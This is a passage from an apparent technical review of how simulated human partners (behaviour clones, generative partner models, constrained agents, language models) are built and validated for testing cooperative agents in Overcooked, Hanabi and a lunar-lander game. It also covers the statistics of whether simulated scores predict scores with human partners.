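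The simulation should also use the study's definition of success. For Simmons and colleagues, that means beating all three rivals. If each comparison has 80% power and the true leads are equal, the chance of beating all three is only about 60%. This is higher than the 51% for independent comparisons because all three use the same agent's scores, so they tend to succeed or fail together.

They did make a calculation similar to a power analysis for the simulated games that track an agent's progress during training, to find out how many starting positions they needed to recognise an improvement. They tested successive versions of some agents on 100 positions, picked out the pairs in which the later version had a higher average, and checked how many positions it took for those improvements to become significant. They settled on 50. But picking only pairs in which the average had risen favoured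 cases where luck had helped the later version. The measured improvements were therefore probably larger on average than the real ones, which 50 positions may be too few to detect.

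## How simulated partners are built and checked

An agent's scores with simulated partners are a useful guide to its scores with human partners only if the simulated partners play enough like people. Some researchers build partners from records of human games. Others use no such records and try to make their partners varied or give them human limitations.

### Cloning players from a few games

Carroll and colleagues built their Overcooked proxies from games between pairs of people, recorded through a web page. After they removed incomplete and low-scoring games, they had 12 to 17 games per layout, each about 1,200 timesteps long. They split each layout's games at random into two sets and fitted a model to each set. One model was a training partner for agents, and the other was the proxy for testing them. Only one kind of agent trained with the proxy, to show how well an agent could do with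 an exact model of its partner.

Each model is a small neural network. Its input is 64 numbers that describe the current state of the game, such as the locations of the other player, the nearest onion and the pots. Its output is a probability for each of the six possible actions. Training adjusts the network to give high probabilities to the actions people took.

The models sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other. Carroll and colleagues therefore made a model take a random action if it had stayed in the same position for three timesteps. As far as they could tell, this rule had little other effect, although a person waiting for soup might stand still for much longer than that.

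The researchers trained five versions of each model and chose one by hand so that the proxy scored slightly higher than the training partner. They thought a slightly stronger proxy would be more realistic because a clone usually plays worse than the people it imitates. When the models played with copies of themselves, most scored about as well as average people on Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, but much lower on Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

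Researchers still use these recordings. Zhang and colleagues fitted their training partners to 70% of the games and their test proxies to the other 30%. This left five games per layout for the test proxies, except in Forced Coordination, which had three. The Forced Coordination proxy therefore represents at most six people, even if it plays millions of games.

### Adding reinforcement learning to a clone

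Hanabi researchers have far more human games, but a clone's mistakes do more damage because three wrong plays can reduce a good score to zero. For the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, a public test of Hanabi agents, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. The players used the H-group conventions, a written collection of strategies that players learn and combine.

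The researchers first fitted clones that took the whole game so far into account. With copies of themselves, the two-player clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of games. The three-player clones, which had less data, scored zero in 76% and 66%. The researchers then trained the clones further by reinforcement learning in self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the original clone's choices. The training minimised

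(1 − λ) × (reinforcement-learning loss) + λ × KL(clone ‖ proxy)

The KL divergence measures how far the proxy's action probabilities are from the clone's:

KL(clone ‖ proxy) = Σ P_clone(action) × ln[ P_clone(action) / P_proxy(action) ]

Suppose the clone gives a hint 80% of the time and discards 20% of the time. The divergence is 0.19 if the proxy chooses each half the time, but 3.2 if it gives the hint only 1% of the time. The penalty therefore allows small changes but heavily penalizes a proxy that abandons a common human move.

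The weight λ sets the balance between winning and imitation. To see its effect, the researchers trained several two-player versions from one clone, then played 5,000 self-play games with each. They also measured how often each version's most likely move was the one a person had made in games kept out of training:

| λ | Human moves predicted | Zero scores in 5,000 games | Perfect scores in 5,000 games |
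|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 113 | 1,166 |
| 0.30 | 65.6% | 3 | 1,564 |
| 0.13 | 60.5% | 0 | 1,599 |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 0 | 247 |
| 0 | 32.7% | 0 | 143 |

The original clone predicted 67.4% of moves. A moderate penalty eliminated almost all the lost games and kept most of the clone's ability to predict people. Without a penalty, the agent drifted into a way of playing that was unfamiliar to people and unlike the clone's. It scored well with copies of itself but badly with the clone.

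The final two-player proxies averaged 22.6 and 23.0 points in self-play, close to the human average of 23.1. The three-player proxies averaged 20.9 and 21.2, about two points below the human average of 22.9.

The proxies stay on the researchers' server. Anyone testing an agent registers the experiment in advance and gets a single run of 1,000 games in each setting. The researchers have published only 3,079 of the human games, partly to encourage methods that need little human data. So far, methods that use the published games have not done best. In the two-player setting, the best agent that used them averaged 19.4 points with the proxies, compared with 21.0 for an off-belief learning agent that used no human games.

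### Sampling a different partner for each game

A clone fitted to many people's games averages their behaviour. Suppose half of them always go clockwise round Coordination Ring and half always go anticlockwise. Where both ways are open, the best prediction for an unknown person is 50% each. A clone that bases its moves only on the current position may therefore go clockwise on one trip and anticlockwise on the next, which none of those people did.

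Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, proposed a partner model called GAMMA that can keep different kinds of player apart. It has two networks. The encoder reduces a recorded game to a short list of numbers, *z*, which can reflect the player's style and skill. The decoder predicts the player's next action from *z* and the game so far. The two networks train together to maximise

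E[ Σ ln P(action | z, game so far) ] − β × KL(encoder's z ‖ standard normal)

The first part rewards accurate predictions. The second keeps the values of *z* close to a standard normal distribution, so researchers can later draw a new *z* at random and get a plausible partner. Because *z* stays the same throughout a game, a partner can keep going clockwise. The agent trains with a newly drawn partner in every game.

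The model can learn from human games, simulated games or both. Liang and colleagues assumed that researchers would have only 20 to 50 human games, too few to train it well, so they trained it on simulated games first and then adjusted it with the human ones. They also encoded the human games, averaged the resulting values of *z*, and drew new partners from a normal distribution centred on that average. They kept the distribution's standard spread, so the method estimates typical human play but not how much people differ.

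Liang and colleagues drew maps of *z* in which the generated partners covered a larger area than a clone or a simulated population. This shows that the model can produce more varied partners, but not that people play in all those ways. The variety also depends on the games the model learned from. On a new layout with both onion and tomato soup, a population trained by Sarkar and colleagues' method never learned to use tomatoes. The partners GAMMA generated after learning from that population's games didn't use tomatoes either.

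GAMMA supplied partners for training, but Liang and colleagues ran simulated tests with a clone fitted to held-out human games. They didn't use this clone to score agents that had trained with another clone, warning that such agents can easily exploit the test clone in ways that wouldn't work with people. For example, if both clones make a random move when stuck, an agent can learn to stand still and wait for them to get out of the way. Fitting the two clones to different games doesn't prevent this, because the weakness comes from how researchers build them.

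### Self-play agents and cross-play pools

Many test partners require no human data. Researchers can use self-play agents from separate training runs, agents saved early in training, or a cross-play pool, in which finished agents trained with several methods play with one another.

*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that simulated test partners are often too similar to the ones an agent trained with. Separate self-play runs can produce much the same strategy, so if an agent trained with a population of self-play agents, testing it with more of them may mostly measure how well it learned that strategy. Cross-play pools can also unfairly favor methods whose training partners resemble the agents in the pool.

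A pool of simulated partners can also miss ordinary human habits. Gessler and colleagues tried the trained Overcooked agents on Carroll and colleagues' public demonstration page. When the human player left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. Testing with simulated partners that never leave plates out would not reveal this problem.

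Researchers can reward simulated partners for different habits instead of relying on chance to make them differ. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* used 12 held-out agents of this kind, citing earlier evidence that such populations vary more like human teams do. ZSC-Eval, a set of tools for testing cooperative agents, adds a procedure for choosing among such partners.

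### Choosing partners that need different responses

Wang and colleagues (2023) generate a candidate partner by giving it an extra reward or penalty for certain events, such as picking up a dish or putting an onion in a pot. Its reward at each timestep is

r_w = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_mφ_m

Here *r* is the ordinary team reward, φ₁ to φ_m record which events have just happened, and the weights *w* set how much each event adds to or subtracts from the partner's reward. The researchers limit the size of the weights and how many can differ from zero. These limits, together with the ordinary reward, keep most partners from sabotaging the game. A second agent trains alongside each candidate partner but receives only the ordinary reward, so it learns to work well with that partner and becomes its approximate best response.

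To get a varied set of partners, Wang and colleagues choose partners whose best responses differ. Choosing partners that merely behave differently may not be enough, since a partner that stands idle and one that wanders around holding an onion may both require the agent to do all the work. They count how often each event happens when a best response plays with its partner, and write the counts as a vector θ. They form a matrix K with entries Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ and look for the set of partners with the largest determinant of K.

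With two partners, the determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram formed by their vectors. Suppose three best responses have the following average counts per game:

- X delivers six onions to the pot and serves no soup, so its vector is (6, 0).
- Y delivers five onions and serves one soup, so its vector is (5, 1).
- Z delivers no onions and serves six soups, so its vector is (0, 6).

For X and Y, the determinant is 36 × 26 − 30² = 36. For X and Z, it is 36 × 36 − 0² = 1,296. The procedure would therefore be much more likely to select the partners of X and Z, which need opposite kinds of help. Trying every possible set would take too long, so the researchers draw many sets at random, favouring those with large determinants, and keep the best. They also add earlier, less skilled versions of the chosen partners.

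An agent's raw average score depends heavily on the strongest partners, because those games have the most points to win. ZSC-Eval instead compares an agent's score with the score of each partner's best response. In the notation used for the other scores, best-response proximity is

BR-Prox(a) = interquartile mean over partners p of [ S(a, p) / S(BR(p), p) ]

If an agent scores 40 with a weak partner and the best response to that partner scores 50, the ratio of the two scores is 0.8. If the agent scores 90 with a strong partner and the best response scores 180, the ratio is 0.5. The agent gets more points with the strong partner but a smaller share of what the best response would get. On this measure, the methods that Wang and colleagues tested did worse with expert partners than with moderate ones.

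The interquartile mean averages only the middle half of the ratios, which makes it less sensitive to a few extreme results. But an agent that fails completely with two of eight partners can get the same result as one that does only slightly worse with those two, because the calculation drops both ratios. Wang and colleagues recommend also reporting the interquartile range, but that can miss the same failures, so it helps to check the lowest ratios as well when choosing an agent for the public. The ratios also depend on best responses that are only approximate. If a best response was trained badly, its low score raises every tested agent's ratio with that partner.

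Partners made with this method can vary and still not behave like people. The researchers choose the events and the limits on the weights, so the partners may have habits that are rare among people and lack ones that are common. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their partners don't fully represent those an agent will meet in use, though they found that rankings of methods with these partners were close to rankings with people on two layouts.

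### Language models as partners

A language model can play a game from a written description, without training on that game. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (Justus and Baber, 2025) tested this in a stag hunt on a five-by-five grid. Two hunters can catch a stag together for 5 points each, or either can catch a hare alone for 1 point. Unlike in Overcooked, the players can receive different rewards, but they still do best by coordinating.

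In the first experiment, Justus and Baber described 15 positions to Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B and asked which target to choose. They compared the answers with the choices of 30 ordinary participants and two expert judges, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The models' agreement with the experts was 0.60 and 0.58, while the ordinary participants' was 0.07. These results suggest that the models are much better proxies for experts than for ordinary players, although Justus and Baber present them as support for using the models as human proxies in general.

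Adding a line such as "You are risk averse" to the instructions changed how often the models chose the hare, so researchers can create partners with different attitudes to risk. In another experiment, the models moved around the grid step by step, and their paths looked similar to those of ten people. This is weak evidence about cooperation, because the paths were compared by eye and the other hunter followed a script. Justus and Baber conclude that the models can't yet fully replicate human adaptability.

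*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) shows this weakness more clearly, although in a game where each player can gain at the other's expense. People cooperated in 56.1% of decisions when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Qwen cooperated every time in both conditions, and Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%. Phi's rate rose from 28% to 50%, the opposite of the human pattern.

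Newer models play better, but not necessarily more like humans. Giving them written conventions might help more. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.4 points with the two-player Hanabi proxies in the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, and 9.9 when its instructions described the H-group conventions. With three players, the description made almost no difference. Each result comes from only 100 games. Chirra and colleagues had newer models write Hanabi programs that use the beginners' level of the same conventions. These programs could be useful test partners, but they would represent only people who know the conventions and apply them consistently.

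### Giving partners human limitations

In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson built simulated partners from laboratory measurements of human reactions and perception. In their lunar-lander game, the agent fires the main engine and its partner fires the side thrusters, so neither can land alone. An ordinary trained partner can respond on every frame, 50 times a second, which no person could do.

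The researchers gave their simulated partners three kinds of delay. A partner receives information about the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late on average. Its chosen action takes effect another 60 to 80 milliseconds later, and after acting it has to wait 120 to 150 milliseconds before starting another. Like human reaction times, each delay varies during play and is occasionally much longer. A partner also has to hold each key it presses for at least 80 milliseconds.

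The partners also miss small changes in speed and tilt. According to Weber's law, people notice a change only if it is a large enough fraction of the original value. If a partner last registered a speed of 1.0 and its threshold is 10%, it continues to act as if the speed were 1.0 until the true value reaches 0.9 or 1.1, even if the change is gradual. The researchers set a minimum threshold for low speeds because a strict percentage would let the partners notice changes too small for a person to see just before landing.

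Each simulated partner is given its own average delays and sensitivity to change. It then learns to land alone through reinforcement learning, with the same rewards as any other agent. Its mistakes and hesitations result from learning to maximize reward under these limits, not from imitating human games.

To see whether the result resembled human play, Simmons and colleagues used the solo games of the 20 people in their pilot. They had 45 constrained and 45 unconstrained agents play from the same ten starting conditions, and measured 22 features of each player's games, such as the length of key presses and the tilt at landing. They compared the groups by energy distance:

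E(X, Y) = 2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

X and X′ are two random players from one group, and Y and Y′ are two from the other. The formula takes the typical difference between the groups and subtracts the typical differences within them. It gives 0 if the two groups have the same distribution.

The constrained agents were 4.12 from the human players, and the unconstrained agents were 7.41 away. The difference was 3.29 (95% interval 1.64 to 4.86), so the constraints very probably made the agents more human-like. Random halves of the human group were 1.19 apart on average (95% of values between 0.57 and 3.03), so the constrained agents were still clearly different from people. Even 1.19 is probably too generous a standard, because two groups of only ten people will differ noticeably by chance.

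The constrained agents were closer to people than the unconstrained agents were on 15 of the 22 features. People pressed the side-thruster keys 0.94 times a second, constrained agents 1.62 times and unconstrained agents 6.12 times. But people pressed nothing 45% of the time, and the unconstrained agents matched this almost exactly. The constrained agents were idle only 31% of the time. They also corrected a tilt in 131 milliseconds, compared with 286 for people. Because 131 milliseconds is shorter than the combined delays before the agents' actions take effect, they were probably anticipating the tilt. They could do this because the researchers had not blurred their information about how fast the craft was rotating.

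These comparisons cover solo play, in which each player controls all the thrusters, so they can't show whether the simulated partners respond to a teammate as people do. The constrained partners also can't see when their teammate is firing the main engine, which a person can tell from the exhaust.

### 96,000 games with unfamiliar partners

Simmons and colleagues then tested agents trained by four methods with partners from four families. The methods were their own, population play and fictitious co-play, which they adapted to the lander, and joint training, in which two agents learned together by taking turns. Each method had ten instances, and each instance played 40 games with each of 15 partners per family, for a total of 96,000 games. With one small exception in the joint-training family, no agent had played with any of these partners before, but each method's agents had trained with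 other partners from one of the families.

| Method | Score with its own family | Score with the other three | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained partners | 203.4 | 266.6 | +63.1 | +23.1 to +125.3 |
| Population play | 277.9 | 242.9 | −34.9 | −58.3 to −15.8 |
| Fictitious co-play | 280.1 | 232.6 | −47.6 | −70.7 to −28.9 |
| Joint training | 242.7 | 222.7 | −19.9 | −51.1 to +5.5 |

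Population play lost about 35 points and fictitious co-play about 48 when the partners came from unfamiliar families. Simmons and colleagues conclude that these two methods, unlike their own, depend on how their training partners were made. A test using only partners from the familiar family would have put the two methods far ahead.

However, the constrained partners were the hardest for every agent to play with. They are familiar only to the new method's agents, so their difficulty may explain much of the pattern. In a rough calculation from the published averages that leaves out these partners, the population-play agents average about 268 with unfamiliar families, 10 points below their score with their own. The fictitious co-play agents average about 258, which is 22 points below their score with their own, and the joint-training agents no longer score lower with unfamiliar families. Some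 dependence on the familiar family may remain, but it is much smaller than it appears in the table.

Simmons and colleagues acknowledge that the changes are not directly comparable between methods. For a fairer comparison, they scored each pair of methods only with families that neither had trained with. Their method was 4.5 points behind population play and 4.0 points ahead of fictitious co-play, with both intervals including zero, and clearly ahead of joint training, by 27.5 points. Training with slow, imprecise partners therefore did not make agents noticeably worse with competent ones. The experiment doesn't show that the agents are better with people, because the human study had not yet been run.

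### Three checks on a proxy

Researchers can check whether a simulated partner predicts people's moves, whether its overall behaviour resembles theirs, and whether its teams score about the same as teams with a person in its place. A simulated partner can pass any one of these checks and fail another.

To check a proxy's predictions, researchers take positions from human games and record the probability the proxy gave to the move the person made in each. The cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln of these probabilities, so a lower loss is better. A loss of 0.54, the average for the two-player Hanabi proxies, corresponds to a typical probability of about 58%. A single very confident mistake can dominate the average, so Carroll and colleagues treated any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%.

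A clone can predict human moves well and still play badly. The three-player Hanabi clones predicted 51% of human moves, compared with 43% and 44% for the final proxies, yet the clones scored zero in most of their own games. The prediction test uses only positions from human games. When a clone plays by itself, one mistake can lead to a position that people rarely reach, where it has few human examples to draw on and is likely to make another mistake.

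Rare mistakes can also ruin games while barely affecting a clone's prediction accuracy. Suppose two clones play 66 turns, about the average length of a two-player game, with a 2% chance on each turn of making a mistake that loses a life. They would lose all three lives in about 15% of games, but those mistakes would change their prediction accuracy by at most two percentage points.

An agent can score well with human-like partners without predicting human moves well. Dizdarević and colleagues trained an agent with a clone based on their entire data set. It averaged 22.6 points with the two-player proxies, close to the 23.1 that people averaged together. But its loss on human moves was 5.0, which means it typically gave the move a person made a probability of less than 1%.

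Checks of overall behaviour usually compare a few averages. Dizdarević and colleagues measured how often players hinted when they could, and how much they knew about the cards they played. The three-player proxies hinted on 46% and 47% of these turns, compared with 49% for people, and knew about as much about their cards. But they scored about two points less than people on average and predicted fewer than half of people's moves. Comparing how often players hint doesn't show whether they mean the same things by their hints.

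The researchers also went through a proxy game move by move and judged that 88% of the moves followed the H-group conventions. This check is more demanding because it considers whether each move made sense in its position. But they report the result for only one game, and two copies of a proxy can follow a convention together without being able to cope with a partner who doesn't. They acknowledge that the ultimate test of their proxies is to have people play with them.

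A proxy can match the average human team score without reproducing the variation between teams. If half of all human pairs deliver 8 soups and the other half deliver 2, a proxy whose teams always deliver 5 has the right average but doesn't resemble either group. Researchers should therefore compare the whole distribution of scores. They should also test the proxy with several different partners, since one that plays normally with a copy of itself may respond strangely to an agent.

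### What most proxies lack

Most proxies don't learn during play as people do. Carroll and colleagues' clones have no memory. The Hanabi proxies remember the current game, and a surprising hint can affect their later moves. But they aren't trained further during testing and they start each game afresh, so they don't adapt to an agent over several games. Simmons and colleagues' partners also have memory within a game but don't adapt to a teammate from one game to the next. Such proxies are better suited to studying first encounters than how well a team plays after practice.

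Most proxies also differ from one another less than people do. In the lander pilot, people held the main-engine key for 562 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 171 between people. The constrained agents averaged 353 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 49. Their scores varied more. Among the 15 constrained test partners, the standard deviation of scores was over 100 points with every method, compared with 7 to 29 in the other families. Drawing each partner's limits at random can therefore produce a wide range of skill, but that range may not match the human one.

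Data collection often removes the weakest players. Carroll and colleagues, for example, discarded low-scoring pairs. The lowest score among the two-player Hanabi games is 1, so games that scored zero under the published rules seem to be missing. Those players had learned a shared set of conventions and averaged 23.1 points together, while the volunteers in Hu and colleagues' 2022 study averaged 14.5 with an expert they had never met. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), which tested Overcooked agents with 40 people, attributes the lower scores of human-AI teams to differences in how much Overcooked the participants had played.

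Testing with a simulated partner of average skill can rank two agents wrongly. Suppose agent A's teams deliver 7 soups with skilled players, 6 with average players and 1 with beginners, while agent B's teams always deliver 5. With the simulated partner, A scores 6 and B scores 5. But if the three groups are equally common, A averages 4.7 soups with people, so B is the better partner.

Most human data come from people playing with other people, so the proxy has few or no examples of how people respond when an agent blocks a doorway for a minute, ignores a finished soup or gives a hint that no person would give. Carroll and colleagues found that their human models predicted the moves of people playing with agents much better than self-play agents did. But they also note that the models predicted real people's moves much less accurately than the proxy's.

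They suggest collecting games between people and the current agent, refitting the human model to those games, retraining the agent, and repeating the process. The human model would then be fitted to situations that the agent creates. However, a very different agent would create new situations, and the researchers would need more human games to learn how people respond to them.

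## What it means for a simulated score to predict a human score

A simulated partner can play rather unlike a person and still rank agents as people would. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, compared six programs that imitate the users of AI assistants. The program that came closest to a reference ranking of the assistants was not the one that behaved most like real users. Researchers therefore have to check separately whether simulated scores predict human ones, and "predict" can mean four things, each harder to achieve than the one before:

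- The method with the highest simulated score also has the highest human score.
- All the methods finish in the same order.
- The gaps between methods are of similar size.
- The scores themselves agree.

These invented scores, in points per game, meet only the least demanding standard:

| Method | Simulated score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 90 |
| B | 150 | 60 |
| C | 140 | 70 |
| D | 100 | 80 |
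| E | 60 | 50 |

Method A scores highest with both simulated and human partners. But with human partners, D rises from fourth place to second, B goes from 50 points ahead of D to 20 points behind, and every method scores lower.

The standard that matters depends on the decision. Someone who wants to release a single agent only needs the right winner. Someone choosing three methods for a human study needs the right order, and in this example would wrongly leave out D. Researchers who use simulated results to plan the size of a human study need the gaps between methods to be right. Only those who want to replace human games need the scores themselves to agree. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) aim for the right relative performance rather than an exact copy of reality. Comparing gaps or scores also requires games of equal length.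 Strouse and colleagues, for example, ran longer games in simulation than with people.

Pearson's correlation, *r*, ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points on a graph of human against simulated scores follow a straight line. It is 0.57 for the scores in the table. Spearman's rank correlation, which uses the rankings instead of the scores, is 0.6. Neither measures whether the scores agree, since both would be 1 if every human score were half the simulated one.

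Rank correlation also penalizes a swap between two nearly equal methods as much as a swap between two very different ones. Li and colleagues (2024) therefore propose another measure. For each method, they find the methods that the simulated scores rank in the wrong order relative to it, and take the largest difference in human score between it and any of them. They then average these values over all the methods. B and D each get 20 points, C gets 10, and A and E get 0, so the average is 10 points, or half a soup.

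### Why 8,000 games can give four data points

To test whether simulated scores predict human scores, researchers plot each agent as one point, with its simulated score on one axis and its human score on the other. If the question is about methods, a study in which 100 people play 8,000 games with agents from four methods gives only four points. More people and games would make the position of each point more precise but would not add points.

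Four methods can be ranked in 24 orders. If simulated scores had no connection with human scores, the simulated and human rankings would still match perfectly 1 time in 24 (about 4%). Anything less than a perfect match is weak evidence of a connection, because 17% of orders differ from a given ranking by at most one swap of neighbours. With five methods there are 120 orders, and 5 of them differ by at most one such swap, so the chance of a match that close is also 1 in 24.

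The 8,000 games are planned in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, which notes that researchers rarely test directly how well cross-play rankings predict results with people. The lunar-lander study is meant to test this, but its simulated results hardly predict an order among the four methods. Averaged over all four families of partners, population play scored 251.7, the researchers' own method 250.8, fictitious co-play 244.4 and joint training 227.7. The only clear prediction is that joint training will come last, which would happen by chance one time in four. The study also has ten instances of each method, but comparing those would test whether simulated scores show which training run turned out best, rather than how the methods rank.

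Correlations from a few agents are just as uncertain. To find a 95% interval, researchers usually convert *r* to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

which is roughly normal with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where *n* is the number of agents. With six agents and a correlation of 0.8, *z* is 1.10 and its standard error is 0.58, so the interval for *z* runs from −0.03 to 2.23. Converted back, the interval for the correlation is −0.03 to 0.98, which includes both no relationship and an almost perfect one. The same correlation would have an interval of 0.42 to 0.94 with 12 agents and 0.59 to 0.91 with 24. The formula assumes that the agents are independent, so six agents from two methods give less information than six from six.

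Machine translation has the same problem, since researchers there check automatic scores against human ratings. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) calculated how well the widely used BLEU score correlated with human ratings in groups of four German–English systems. The correlation was 1 for the systems that people ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four, even though the two groups share three systems.

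*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five robot-control programs in simulation and on a real robot. In one simulator, the rank correlation with the real results was 1.0 when the researchers reworded the robot's instructions and 0.0 when they changed how the scene looked. The simulator may be worse at predicting the effects of visual changes, but with five programs, moving one from first place to last is enough to lower a perfect rank correlation to 0. With 20 programs, the same move would lower it only to 0.71.

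### How noise lowers a correlation

Human averages contain luck as well as real differences between agents. Reliability is the share of their variation that reflects real differences. If the agents' true human scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and each measured average has a standard error of 8.2, the reliability is 10² / (10² + 8.2²), or about 0.6. Simulated averages can rest on thousands of games, so their reliability may be 0.95. If the errors in the two sets of scores are independent, then on average, approximately,

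observed correlation = true correlation × √(simulated reliability × human reliability)

If the simulated scores have a reliability of 0.95 and the human scores 0.6, a true correlation of 0.9 would show up as 0.9 × √(0.95 × 0.6), or about 0.68. Readers might conclude that the simulation is mediocre, although most of the shortfall comes from the small human study. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) points out that noise in human ratings keeps even a perfect predictor's correlation below 1. With a human reliability of 0.6, the expected limit is √0.6, or 0.77. Testing four times as many people would raise the human reliability to 0.86 and the expected correlation to 0.81.

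Noise in the human study can also make a correct simulated ranking look wrong. Suppose one method is really 5 points better than another with people, and the standard error of the difference is 10 points, as in the 60-person study used earlier. The human study will then put the two methods in the wrong order 31% of the time.

Researchers can estimate the reliability of the human scores by splitting the participants at random into two halves, averaging each agent's scores in each half, and correlating the two sets of averages. If this correlation is *h*, the reliability of the full study is 2h / (1 + h), so *h* = 0.43 gives a reliability of 0.6. Dividing the observed correlation between simulated and human scores by the square root in the formula then estimates the true correlation.

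This correction is risky with few agents. With six, the estimate of *h* is so uncertain that the corrected correlation can easily exceed 1, so researchers should also report the uncorrected value and its interval. Splitting only the people also ignores differences between training runs. To support a conclusion about methods, the two halves of the participants should play with agents from different training runs of each method.

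### Pooled kitchens and selected agents

Noise makes a simulation look worse than it is, but combining layouts can make it look much better. Here are invented scores for three methods on two layouts:

| Method | Easy layout, simulated | Easy layout, human | Hard layout, simulated | Hard layout, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 190 | 95 | 70 | 35 |
| C | 200 | 90 | 80 | 30 |

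Within each layout, the simulated scores rank the methods in the reverse order of the human scores, a correlation of −1. But when all six points are combined, the correlation is 0.96, because both simulated and human scores are higher in the easy kitchen. That difference between layouts doesn't help researchers choose a method. They can remove the misleading agreement by subtracting each layout's average from its scores before combining them.

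Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *InterviewPlayground*, tested five AI interviewers on three topics with simulated participants and with 450 real ones. Across 12 measures, such as answer length and the number of leading questions, the correlation between simulated and human results averaged 0.86. Each correlation used 15 points, one for each interviewer on each topic. Some of the agreement may arise because some topics draw longer or more relevant answers whichever interviewer is asking. Correlations within each topic would be a better guide to choosing an interviewer, although each would use only five points.

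The choice of agents can also distort the correlation between simulated and human scores. Human games are expensive, so researchers often test with people only the agents that did well in simulation. For example, Strouse and colleagues used simulated partners as a "cheap proxy" to help choose which agents people would play with. This is a sensible way to save money, but the chosen agents have similar simulated scores, and this narrower range tends to lower the correlation. If scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.8 among all agents falls to about 0.55 among the quarter with the highest simulated scores.

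The simulation may therefore still have been useful for eliminating the bad agents, even if its scores correlate poorly with human scores among such finalists. A high correlation among all agents also doesn't show that it can choose between the finalists. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) finds that the improvements in automatic scores that researchers commonly report may not reliably predict human judgements, and calls for better measures when systems differ little. Most papers on new training methods have to make this kind of close comparison.

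Including one or two terrible agents raises the correlation between simulated and human scores. Mathur and colleagues describe an automatic score whose correlation with human ratings fell from 0.92 across 22 English–German translation systems to −0.01 when two outliers were removed. In Overcooked, agents trained by ordinary self-play can easily have the same effect. In the human comparison by Wang and colleagues (2023), they came last on both layouts, with people and with every kind of simulated partner.

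### A study that could settle the question

A decisive study needs many agents trained by different procedures. Researchers could train 24 agents in 24 ways, using different methods and variants of them, such as larger or smaller populations of training partners. The agents should range fairly evenly from poor to good, so that one very poor agent doesn't determine the correlation between simulated and human scores. The researchers should also report the correlation among the better half of the agents, because those are the ones people would choose between in practice.

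Before any human participant plays, researchers should publish every agent's simulated score on each layout, state which set of simulated partners provides the main prediction, and define success for each of the four standards. Otherwise they could try several kinds of partner and report the one that happened to match the human results. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) recommends evaluating a simulator on different human data from the data used to improve it.

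Ivey and colleagues came close to this standard. They finished designing their simulation before comparing it with the human results. Afterwards, they changed only the mix of traits among the simulated participants, such as willingness to share sensitive information, to match estimates from surveys of the real participants. The predictions therefore used a little information from the human study.

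*Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), a study of robot simulators, suggests adjusting a simulator's settings to increase its correlation with reality. That may well improve the simulator, but the higher correlation has to hold for agents that weren't used to choose the settings, because with few agents and many settings, researchers could get a good match by chance.

The human part of the study would be large but feasible. Suppose 150 people play on each layout, and each person plays one game with each of 12 of the 24 agents, all on the same layout. Each agent then gets 75 games per layout. Assume a standard deviation of 10 points between agents, along with the standard deviations invented for the earlier power calculation (40 points for luck and 15 for the fit between person and agent). The reliability of the human averages is then about 0.8, and a true correlation of 0.9 would be observed as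 about 0.78 on each layout, with an interval from about 0.55 to 0.90. Two layouts would take 300 people and 3,600 games, less than twice as many games as in Strouse and colleagues' study.

Researchers could use the same data to measure how well one group of people predicts another, which is a fairer benchmark than a correlation of 1. If they split the 150 people on a layout into two groups of 75, the two groups' averages should correlate at about 0.67. Simulated scores with a true correlation of 0.9 with human scores should correlate at about 0.72 with either group's averages. They would predict one group's results slightly better than the other group does, because luck has almost averaged out of the simulated scores. They would rank agents on that layout about as well as 60 human games per agent would.

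If the simulated scores instead had a correlation of only 0.4 with each group's averages, while the two groups' averages still had a correlation of 0.67 with each other, noise could not explain the difference. The simulation would be missing much of what the two groups agree on about which agents are good partners.

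## Whether simulated scores have predicted human scores

Several research groups have tested the same methods with simulated partners and with people. In most of these studies, the method that scored highest in simulation also scored highest with people, though predicting the top method is the least demanding kind of prediction. There is much less evidence on whether simulation predicts the full ranking, and it comes mainly from one experiment that ranked five methods on two Overcooked layouts. Simulation clearly failed to predict human results in one case, where two agents scored similarly with a human proxy but people scored far higher with one of them.

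### The same winner in two early studies

Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained by self-play or population play scored very well when paired with themselves but badly with the human proxy, where they struggled to match even an agent cloned from human players. The agent trained with a behaviour-cloned human model did much better with the proxy. With people, it beat both the self-play and population-play agents on three layouts and roughly matched the better of them on the other two. Scores with the proxy therefore correctly predicted which agent would do best with people, but overstated the differences between agents.

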